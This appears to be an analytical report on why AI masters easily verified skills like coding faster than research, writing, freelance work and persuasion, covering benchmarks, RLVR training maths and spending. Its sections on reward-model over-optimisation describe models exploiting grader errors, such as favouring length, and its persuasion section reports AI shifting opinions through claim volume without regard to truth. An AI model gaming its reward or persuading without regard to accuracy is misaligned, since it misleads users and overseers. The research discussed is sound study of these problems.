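AI may also be speeding up research a great deal without good judgement. The Noahpinion article *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, an estimate that relies on data outsiders can't examine. It also describes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI research, like mathematics, has many easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough to look. If he is right, a laboratory could advance quickly by trying many mediocre ideas, and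 its pace would be weak evidence of how good its agents' research taste is.

### Prose

The authors who graded the agents' two papers also scored them for clarity, giving one 1 out of 4 and the other 2, even though the experiment's organisers had already found the drafts inscrutable and asked for a rewrite. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the writing "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, couldn't quickly separate what mattered from what didn't. The paper on personas had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' version had 15.

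Members of the public have judged AI's writing more favorably, though in a different genre. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with either an AI or a professional fundraiser, then rated their partner. They rated the AI's arguments as stronger, said they learned more from it, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

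The contrast doesn't prove that experts are harder to please, because the two groups read different texts for different reasons. A reviewer has to find out whether a paper's conclusion follows from its evidence, while someone chatting about a charity can enjoy a clear, informative message without checking it. The participants also weren't good at detecting false claims. In the same research, their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. These lay ratings measure whether prose is pleasant and seems informative, which is only part of what makes it good.

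There isn't even a widely respected measure of how well AI writes fiction. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, says existing benchmarks for creative writing are not "that deep or compelling". A convincing test would give AI systems and named human writers the same brief, hide who wrote what, and report how often the judges agreed. Even then, an average score could mislead, because a story that half the readers love and the other half can't finish would look mediocre. The common belief that AI's fiction lags behind its programming may well be correct, but it is much harder to test than the claim about research.

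### Professional work

Two benchmarks of paid work outside programming support different conclusions. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from a wide range of digital occupations. The model receives the documents it needs and usually returns another document, which experts compare with a human professional's. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. A grader compares the AI's attempt with the client's brief and the work the client accepted from a human freelancer, then decides whether the attempt would probably have satisfied the client.

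Burnham described GDPval as close to saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the top for it to distinguish them well. He said the Remote Labor Index definitely wasn't. Much of the difference is in the material, since GDPval tasks mostly require text, while the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index mostly require images and other media. Burnham recounts one job in which a client wanted the Superman logo drawn in a graphics program and the AI submitted an unrecognisable blob.

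The two benchmarks also use different standards, since one compares AI work with human work and the other tests whether a client could use it. Suppose that an AI and a consultant each write a market report, and both get one important figure wrong. An expert might prefer the AI's report because it is better organised, but a client who has to present that figure to a board would reject both. An AI can therefore do well in comparisons with human work while often failing to produce something a client could use.

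Difficulty of scoring doesn't explain why the freelance jobs lag. Anyone can spot a bad logo at a glance, but an expert has to read a consulting report closely to find its weaknesses. On these two benchmarks, AI is further behind on the work that is easier for a person to judge. This is evidence against a simple forecast that AI will master skills sooner if they are easier to score. However, paying a person to look at a logo still costs more than running an automatic test, so it may be hard to train AI at scale even on work with obvious flaws.

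The graders' task will also change as AI improves. Burnham thinks a rough visual judgement is enough for now because the failures are so dramatic, but he expects finer judgements to be harder. For example, graders may agree that a blob isn't a logo but disagree about which of two competent logos a client would want. Low scores on the Remote Labor Index are therefore fairly trustworthy, but future scores near the human level will be more open to dispute.

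Rubrics can make some professional work easier to score. In a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, an AI model uses detailed rubrics to grade tasks from corporate law, consulting and investment banking. The model being tested might have to work out whether a data breach violated European privacy law, and lose a point if it doesn't explain how a particular clause applies. These rubrics cover the parts of legal work that an expert can list beforehand, but they don't measure whether a model would notice a problem missing from the list.

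Near-perfect scores on GDPval wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, thinks GDPval's designers wanted an early sign of automation and didn't get one, because productivity statistics don't show the effect that the scores suggested. Burnham compares the tasks to fixing bugs, which AI has largely taken over without replacing software engineers. If that comparison is right, then in both white-collar work and programming, AI is strong at tasks that somebody else has defined and weaker at deciding what needs doing.

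### Persuasion

Researchers can score persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, even though persuading someone seems as open-ended as writing an essay. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for British policy questions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. These experiments and a later test on donations covered 18,978 conversations.

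The human competitors were unusually strong. They included the top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
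| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. When people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who talked to an AI donated 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser whose firm had raised funds for that charity donated 6.6 pence more than the control group.

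Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. It also made fewer factual claims, 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

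Whether this makes AI a superhuman persuader depends on whether speed counts. The definition of a superhuman coder includes speed, so it seems fair to count it here too. By that standard, AI is already superhuman at persuading strangers by text in a single conversation. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on donations.

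The experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. The number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Christiano contrasts persuading people with helping them figure out what is true, and these results cover only persuasion, which is easier to measure.

Persuasion also shows how easily someone could protect the forecast from contrary evidence. A critic could say that persuasion is hard to score and AI has already mastered it, so the forecast is wrong. A defender could reply that opinion surveys score persuasion, so the result fits the forecast. A fair test requires classifying each skill as easy or hard to score before seeing how well AI does at it. Persuasion is moderately expensive to score, because every grade requires a real conversation with a person, and the grades are so noisy that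 a reliable comparison takes hundreds of conversations or more.

Even so, it clearly helped that persuasion could be measured. The researchers told the AI to focus on providing information because earlier experiments had found that strategy the most persuasive. It is harder to find the best strategy for coming up with good research ideas, because their quality is harder to measure.

Forecasting, like persuasion, takes broad judgement but can still be scored. An election prediction can be checked once the result is known, so the main obstacle to practice is the wait. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by asking a model about past events that its training text doesn't cover.

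### Does pass-or-fail judgement hide progress?

Rejected papers and unusable logos show that AI's work falls below a standard, but not whether it is getting closer. To examine this, a researcher asked 12 language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce the same experiment from the 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*. In the experiment, two programs take turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a judge that sees only six pixels. One program argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

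The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but pass-or-fail scoring made the ability seem to appear all at once, because almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. In some of the later failures, GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate.

The overall verdict can change so late because the model has to meet every requirement to complete the task. Suppose a model meets each of 14 requirements with probability q, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability q¹⁴. At q = 0.8, the model meets about 11 requirements on average but completes the task only 4% of the time. At 0.95 it completes the task 49% of the time, and at 0.99, 87% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can break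 several, but steady improvement on individual requirements can still look like a sudden jump in the completion rate.

The researcher also argues that a task can look impossible to score because the attempts are so bad. In 2023, hopeless attempts would all have scored about the same on a checklist, so the scores would have been no use for training. Once models could produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. Some skills may therefore become easier to score as AI gets better at them, which complicates any fixed list of hard-to-score skills.

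This was one task, though, and the researcher who made the argument also wrote the criteria. The task was to write code for a published experiment, so there was a known result to aim for, and later models may have seen more discussion of the paper in training. Reproducing an experiment also doesn't require deciding whether it is worth doing. There may be no equivalent list of 14 requirements for a good research question, and even if there were, a question could meet all of them and still be dull.

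The failed NeurIPS papers still show a few signs of progress. The researchers rejected one of them but gave it 3 out of 4 for originality. Earlier trial runs without extended reasoning produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing. But nobody has put older models through the same test, so we can't tell how quickly the models' research is improving.

Most programming benchmarks are also scored pass or fail, so that kind of scoring can't by itself explain why programming looks further ahead. But METR's tasks range from very short ones to ones that take a person many hours, so a better model nearly always passes a few that its predecessor failed. The research test had a single pass mark, set at the level of a leading conference. Smaller research questions, taking a specialist anywhere from an hour to a week, would show slower progress that a conference rejection can't. Experts would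 still have to grade every answer, though, and careful grading took days, which is partly why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

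## Why might a checkable answer make a skill easier to learn?

Experts needed days to grade two AI-written research papers, and training a model takes far more grades. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published family of language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its training schedule for a model with 70 billion parameters had 400,000 attempts, all graded by a program. At one working day per attempt, an expert would have needed about 1,600 years to grade them.

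A verifier can give a model more grades than a human judge can, and those grades arrive sooner and contain fewer mistakes. A test suite can grade a superhuman programmer as easily as a beginner, whereas a human judge may not recognise work beyond their own understanding. The model can also run the same check while it works.

### One training step

RLVR pushes a model towards answers that a verifier accepts. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

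J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − γ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

In this notation, x is a problem, y is an answer, and θ is the model's adjustable internal numbers. The model, π_θ, assigns a probability to every possible answer to x. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. E means the average over the model's answers, so E[r(x, y)] is its success rate.

The other term is a penalty for changing too much. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from π_ref, usually a fixed copy of the model from before this stage of training:

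KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ(y|x) · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. The number γ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the old model.

The reward can come from a model instead of a program. Developers were already using nearly the same formula with a reward model before RLVR, which *Tulu 3* describes as the older method with a verifier in place of that model. In this part of training, the difference between programming and prose is therefore the quality and supply of the reward, r.

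Suppose the problem is to write a function that takes a list of appointments and reports whether any two overlap. The model writes 16 programs, which differ because it picks each piece of text partly at random. A computer runs all 16 against the tests. Four pass every test and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0.

Common training algorithms then shift the rewards so that they average zero, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. The average here is 0.25, so each passing program ends up with +0.75 and each failing one with −0.25. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a program gets that program's number. Training changes θ a little to make the tokens of the passing programs more probable and those of the failing programs less probable. In the notation of *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of models trained this way, the change follows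 the average of

(r − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

where b is a baseline, in this case the average reward, and the rest of the expression is the direction in which to move θ to make answer y more likely. The slightly changed model then attempts the next problem.

This way of learning is crude because training makes every line of a passing program more likely, even a pointless one. Pointless lines also appear in programs that fail, so the mistake averages out, but only over many problems. This is one reason training needs so many grades.

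The model also learns nothing from the step when all 16 programs fail, because every reward then equals the average. That happens in 3% of cases for a model that is right 20% of the time, and in 85% of cases for a model that is right 1% of the time. A verifier is therefore of little use until the model sometimes succeeds.

### Verifier's law

In July 2025, Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", by which he meant that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main reason is that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. Tasks that meet his five conditions for easy verification can be graded in a way that allows this.

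Wei compares the work of solving a task with the work of checking the answer. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims are far easier to make than to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but learning whether it is good for people would take years.

Preparation can make checking easier. Reading a program for errors is tedious, but someone who writes a thorough set of tests can then check any number of programs quickly. This part of Wei's argument is compatible with the effort explanation, since some skills may be hard to score only because nobody has done the preparation. But he doesn't think preparation is always enough.

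Wei's mechanism is more convincing than his evidence for the law. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark that doesn't meet his first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, the solved benchmarks would look much the same even if AI learned hard-to-score skills just as quickly, because few people would have measured those skills. The law is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task was impossible.

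In *Verifiability*, published in November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier computing. He argues that in the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether someone could write down exact rules for the work, as with bookkeeping or typing. Developers of neural networks don't write the rules. They choose an objective and use training to search for a network that meets it, so the question now is whether AI can practise the task.

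According to Karpathy, a model can practise a task only if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. A task can have a clear score and still not meet these conditions. A company that sells a factory learns the exact price it got, but it can't sell the same factory to the same buyer ten thousand times to find the best negotiating tactics. When a model can't practise a skill, it has to rely on imitation or on what it learned from other tasks, which is why Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag.

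Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the time people spend watching videos. That last measure has the same weakness as time spent on Facebook's news feed. His conditions predict which numbers AI will learn to raise, but not whether those numbers measure the skill we care about.

AI may not have practised a task even if it could. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach asks why models that are so good at code give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. The answer is easy to check: you should drive, because the car has to be there to be washed.

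### Random mistakes and shared ones

The effect of judges' mistakes on training depends on whether the judges make the same ones. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gets 16 tries, the chance that a perfect verifier accepts at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%.

If a judge replaces the verifier and approves 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, many of the approved answers will be wrong. When 20 of 100 answers are right, the judge approves 14 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 37% of the approved answers are right. More tries give more approved answers, but the share that are right stays the same.

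Five judges of the same quality do better than one if they make their mistakes independently and the majority decides. The majority approves 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, which raises the share of approved answers that are right to about 56%. If all five share the same bias, such as favoring a confident tone, they approve the same answers and the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

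| Who approves the answer | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 100% |
| One judge | 37% |
| Majority of 5 independent judges | 56% |
| Majority of 15 independent judges | 83% |
| Majority of 25 independent judges | 93% |
| Any number of judges with the same blind spot | 37% |

Developers can reduce random error by adding more judges, but adding judges of the same kind doesn't remove a bias they share. Most panels have some of both kinds of error. Suppose that 10% of wrong answers fool every judge and that the judges' other mistakes are independent. If 20 of every 100 answers are right, a very large panel would approve those 20 and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so at most about 71% of the approved answers would be right.

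Independent mistakes and shared biases also affect training differently. With independent mistakes, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones (0.7 against 0.3), so the average training step points in the right direction, but individual steps are much noisier. The reward's variance divided by the square of the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers rises from 0.16 with a perfect verifier to about 1.47. The model can still get equally reliable steps, but it needs roughly nine times as many graded attempts. With a shared bias, wrong answers that every judge accepts earn the full reward, and training makes them more common.

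Tests are imperfect verifiers too. They have almost no random error, because the same program nearly always gets the same result, but they can fail to check something that matters. Keles, a programmer who writes about verification, doubts that any two people would write exactly the same tests for a system, because they would have different ideas about what matters. Programming's advantage is that a team that finds a gap can add a test, which then checks every later attempt with almost no extra work. A human judge's taste is harder to correct, and it is harder even to show that it needs correcting.

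### A biased grader under pressure

A reward model is a single grader that scores every attempt. Once trained, it gives the same answer the same score each time, so even accidental gaps in its training data become fixed errors. The model it grades can learn to produce answers that exploit those errors. The reward model's score then keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

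Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict the gold model's choices, using up to 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

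The gold score rose at first and later fell. One of their two methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy rated highest. For this method the gold score followed

R = d · (a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the proxy. True quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. The researchers found this formula with n up to 1,000 and then checked it up to 60,000, where it still held. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

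Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of random noise alone. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers by that score selects partly for quality and partly for noise. When quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality then rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Since it did fall in the experiments, either the random noise did not fit these assumptions or the optimisation was exploiting systematic errors.

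Larger proxies and more comparisons helped. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off between true quality and distance from the original model, and it worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warned this result might depend on their settings.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train a model directly on preferences follow the same kind of curve. Length was one feature the models could easily exploit, and smaller models relied on it more heavily. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

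A study from September 2026 asked how far more judgements can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, again used a large reward model as the source of truth and trained small proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit for a simplified version of the problem, in which the possible answers vary in quality by a standard deviation σ. The largest achievable gain is roughly

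σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given problem, and K is how far training may move the model, measured by KL divergence. A formula of this shape fitted their experiments closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

Because of the logarithm, extra judgements add little to the gain. If we ignore p and let K be as large as is useful, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only 41%. Doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. Moving the model further than the comparisons can support doesn't help either, because it risks over-optimisation.

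Random errors in the comparisons didn't change the shape of this law, which fits the example of the independent judges. But the study had no gap between the source of truth and what people want, so the law may overstate how well training on human judgement works. Training may also work better in practice than the law predicts, because the law assumes someone picks the comparisons in advance. Developers who keep collecting judgements on the model's latest answers might get more from each judgement.

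Verifiers don't entirely prevent over-optimisation. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, letting the model move further from its starting point usually lowered its average score across a wide range of tests, because a verifier for school mathematics checks only mathematics. Still, adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's gave worse results on mathematics than using the verifier alone. The experiment covered one kind of task and one family of models, but it suggests that a biased grade can do harm even alongside a reliable one.

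### Waiting for the grade

Testing code takes seconds, but it can take years to learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing. If each round of training waited two years for its grades, only ten rounds would fit into the two decades of the forecast. With a ten-second wait, about six million would fit into two years.

Money can't fix slow feedback the way it can fix a shortage of grades. A rich laboratory could test a thousand ideas at once, but it would still have to wait for the results before using them to choose better ones. Wei thinks quicker iteration is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

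Late grades are also less useful. Over two years, a competitor may publish first or a key researcher may leave, so the outcome will partly reflect luck. Reinforcement learning also works best on a model's own recent attempts, and the *Tulu 3* team always trained on the second most recent batch. Two-year-old attempts would come from an obsolete model and mostly show mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

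Developers can look for earlier signs of how an idea will turn out, such as the result of a small pilot study or an expert's prediction. But these signs only approximate the real result, and a model trained on them will learn to exploit any bias in them. Developers could also use old ideas whose results are known, but the model may already have read about those results. Old ideas also test whether the model can judge other people's ideas, which is only part of having good ones.

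### Improving in small steps

A detailed score can guide the search for a solution before any attempt fully succeeds. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. Every valid attempt can be scored by the size of the outer hexagon, so the system can keep the changes that make it smaller and build on them.

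Suppose a good solution needs ten separate improvements, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the next one. If the score rises with every improvement, the search takes about 1,000 attempts. If the only grade is pass or fail, and an attempt must get all ten right at once, it takes about 100¹⁰ attempts, or a hundred billion billion. Few real problems divide so neatly, and a search can get stuck where no small change helps, but the difference is large enough that it would remain in much messier problems.

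Software has many checkable scores, including the share of tests passed, running time and memory use. An essay has no obvious equivalent. An editor can say that a new draft is better than the last, but the editor's preferences may be inconsistent after fifty small changes. Following a reward model's preferences over that many changes may make the essay longer and more confident.

However, this kind of search can produce a superhuman result without giving the system a superhuman skill. Wei compares it to overfitting, in which a system does well on one problem without getting better at others. He thinks that is fine when the problem is valuable and unsolved. This matters for the forecast because some of AI's best results on easy-to-score tasks may come from long searches, and a system that has to run a new search each time may be too expensive for everyday work.

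### Checking while solving

A check also helps after training. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again before anyone sees the result. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the whole task without an error only 8% of the time. If it catches and fixes four out of five errors as it goes, each step ends up right 99% of the time and the task succeeds 61% of the time.

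This only works if the model can use the check while it is working. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition mathematics problem that only people with the answer key can grade. Developers can use both in training, but on a new problem only the coding agent can run the grader itself. Kim adds that an agent can create its own checks, including checks for parts of a problem. A model that can't verify a whole proof might still test one formula by trying some numbers.

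RLVR seems to teach models to work in this way. Karpathy wrote in a review of 2025, quoted on software developer Willison's blog (2025), that models trained against automatic rewards learn by themselves to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go "back and forth to figure things out". *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also credits large-scale RLVR with longer and more deliberate reasoning before the final answer.

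A model can reread its own essay too, but it has the same blind spots as when it wrote the essay, so it will probably accept the same arguments again. Running a program gives the model information it didn't already have. Some parts of writing and research also allow outside checks, such as looking up a quotation or repeating a calculation, so the disadvantage is greatest where no such check exists.

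### Three objections

Language models learned to write fluent prose in pretraining without a verifier because the text itself supplied the right answers. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* explains that this counts as imitation learning, because it pushes the model to recreate patterns in mostly human-written text. A model can become fluent this way because the internet is full of fluent text, but that doesn't necessarily mean a model can learn to write well without a verifier.

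Imitation is less effective at taking a model beyond its examples. Wei says in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that developers use imitation to get a model to succeed some of the time, then turn to rewards because the model's strengths differ from people's. His example is math word problems, where reinforcement learning works better than copying human solutions. For research judgement, the examples themselves are poor, because published papers show the ideas researchers pursued but rarely mention the ones they sensibly dropped.

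This objection narrows the structural explanation. The lack of a checkable answer could explain why AI would struggle to surpass the best authors, but not why it would write worse than an ordinary author, since there is plenty of ordinary writing to imitate. Even so, a model that has learned from thousands of excellent writers might combine their strengths in a way that none of them could, though nobody knows how good its writing would become.

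The structural explanation is harder to apply to people, because scientists and editors acquire good judgement over a career without a verifier and with far fewer than 400,000 grades. A partial answer is that they get more feedback than it seems. Wei describes the daily routine of AI research as guessing what matters, running an experiment and comparing the result with the guess. Small experiments let researchers do this several times quickly and develop intuition, and the respect of colleagues is also a reward. But small experiments mostly teach people to predict results, and researchers may get only a handful of grades in a lifetime on their choice of a whole research direction.

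People, like other animals, also start learning with brains already shaped by what Karpathy calls an "outer loop of evolution" (quoted in Khire, 2026, *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*). Khire concludes that animals still seem much better than language models at learning from little data and at applying what they learn elsewhere. Pretraining might give models some of what evolution gave people, but so far models can't learn from as few grades as people can.

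The human example therefore shows that hard-to-score skills need huge numbers of grades only under current training methods. A developer who found a way for models to learn as much from each grade as a person does would remove much of programming's advantage, even though the tasks would be the same. The structural explanation depends on how well today's methods suit different tasks, so it could stop being true within the forecast's two decades.

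A task may also look impossible to score only because current attempts are too poor to rank, as with the early attempts to reproduce the debate experiment. If a panel rejects all 16 research proposals in a training step, the model learns nothing from them. An observer might then blame the difficulty of judging research when the real problem is that the proposals are all bad. Wei's condition that a grader can rank many solutions to the same problem therefore depends on the solutions as well as the task.

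But better attempts can also be harder to grade. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* recounts how an AI-generated physics paper looked good enough at first glance to Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing. After someone else examined it more closely, he concluded it was worthless. He would probably have rejected an incoherent paper at once. Scoring may therefore get easier as AI improves from hopeless to competent, then harder again as it approaches the judges' level. Programming has less of this problem, because a sophisticated program that gives the wrong output fails the same test as a clumsy one.

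## How much of the gap could come from where developers put their effort?

Effort could explain a large part of the gap, but outsiders can't measure how much, because no leading AI company appears to have published what it spends on training in each field. Developers had several reasons to favour programming. Customers pay for it, developers use it themselves, programmers have published enormous amounts of code, and coding agents might speed up AI research. Only the supply of code has much effect on how easily a model learns to program. The other reasons would apply even if essays were as easy to grade as programs.

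### Why developers favour programming

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and handle office work, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, a Hindustan Times article on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October. The article doesn't give separate figures for software and office work. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put the annual recurring revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion and growing.

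But demand alone can't explain why developers have focused so much on programming. Patel (2025) points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and programmers earn only a fraction of that. A company that chose its focus by market size alone would also have worked very hard on law, consulting and management. AI tools for programming may have sold first because they worked first, in which case the heavy spending on programming is partly a result of its lead.

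Developers also find a coding agent's faults quickly because they use it all day, whereas they would have to bring in lawyers to find the faults in a legal assistant. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, but it gives an idea of how much practice Anthropic's staff get at judging a coding agent.

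Programmers have also done much of the work of preparing training material for free. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expected AI to take over software engineering early, partly because there are far more software engineers than researchers and sites such as GitHub hold so much of the engineers' work. Public projects often include records of old bugs, their fixes, and the tests that confirmed the fixes. A developer can restore a project to its state before a fix, ask a model to fix the bug, and run the tests. Chris Barber and Epoch AI's JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about this kind of training material, and report that restoring a project this way is relatively cheap, while a good replica of office software such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

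This preparation counts as effort, even though AI companies didn't do it. AI might be better at law today if lawyers had spent decades publishing their drafts with a reliable record of which ones succeeded. But programmers write tests because a computer can run them, so programming's head start also comes partly from the task itself.

The hope of speeding up AI research may be developers' strongest motive for focusing on coding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company with that plan would invest heavily in coding agents even if nobody else wanted them.

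However, the same plan is a reason to invest in research judgement, because a loop that runs experiments quickly but chooses them badly still needs people to choose them. If Anthropic has wanted both skills and has got further with programming, a lack of motive can't explain the difference. The difference could still come from the company working on coding first because it was the more obvious next step.

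Developers also started training models on hard-to-score qualities first. Barber and Denain note that reinforcement learning from people's judgements, and from a model's judgements of whether answers followed written principles, came before the training tasks for mathematics and code. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, because developers were mainly trying to make models helpful and well behaved rather than great at writing novels.

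### What developers spend

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate how Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Computing for research and training took $4.1 billion, running the models for customers took $2.7 billion, and staff and everything else took $2.9 billion. The estimate doesn't list spending on training data separately, so we can't tell from it how much of that spending went to programming data.

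Some spending figures exist for *training environments*. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a code project or a spreadsheet program, where a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions a year with suppliers focused on coding and on operating ordinary software. Wing VC expected this spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be well short of $1 billion. The two figures may be compatible, because companies don't buy everything they discuss buying and Wing VC counted only some of the suppliers.

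AI companies also pay for human expertise. Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. That figure comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of another report in The Information. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue, or roughly $2.3 million a day, to contractors, who include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates.

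Hard-to-score skills therefore already receive some of the money. In February, Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) quoted Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, predicting that millions of people would spend the next decade teaching machines judgement, nuance and taste. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Mercor's contractors also include programmers, and without a breakdown of spending by field, we can't tell whether writers' and lawyers' work has received a tenth as much money as programming or nearly as much.

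By a rough estimate, a billion dollars would buy at least 500,000 training tasks with automatic graders, but fewer than 20,000 research questions with every attempt graded by an expert. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. If the task comes with an automatic grader, scoring any number of attempts adds little more than the cost of computing. Mercor's contractors earn up to $100 an hour, according to Мінфін. If an expert at that rate takes an eight-hour day to grade one research proposal, and a model writes 64 proposals for each question, grading costs $51,200 per question.

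That is a large disadvantage, but 20,000 questions would still be a lot of practice. Grading them would take about 5,000 experts a year, and Mercor already had more than 30,000 contractors in February. A developer could reduce the cost by training a reward model on some of the grades. The cost of expert grading would therefore not by itself stop a company with Anthropic's revenue from training models in research judgement. Finding 5,000 people whose research judgement is worth copying would be harder, and the best of them would charge far more than $100 an hour.

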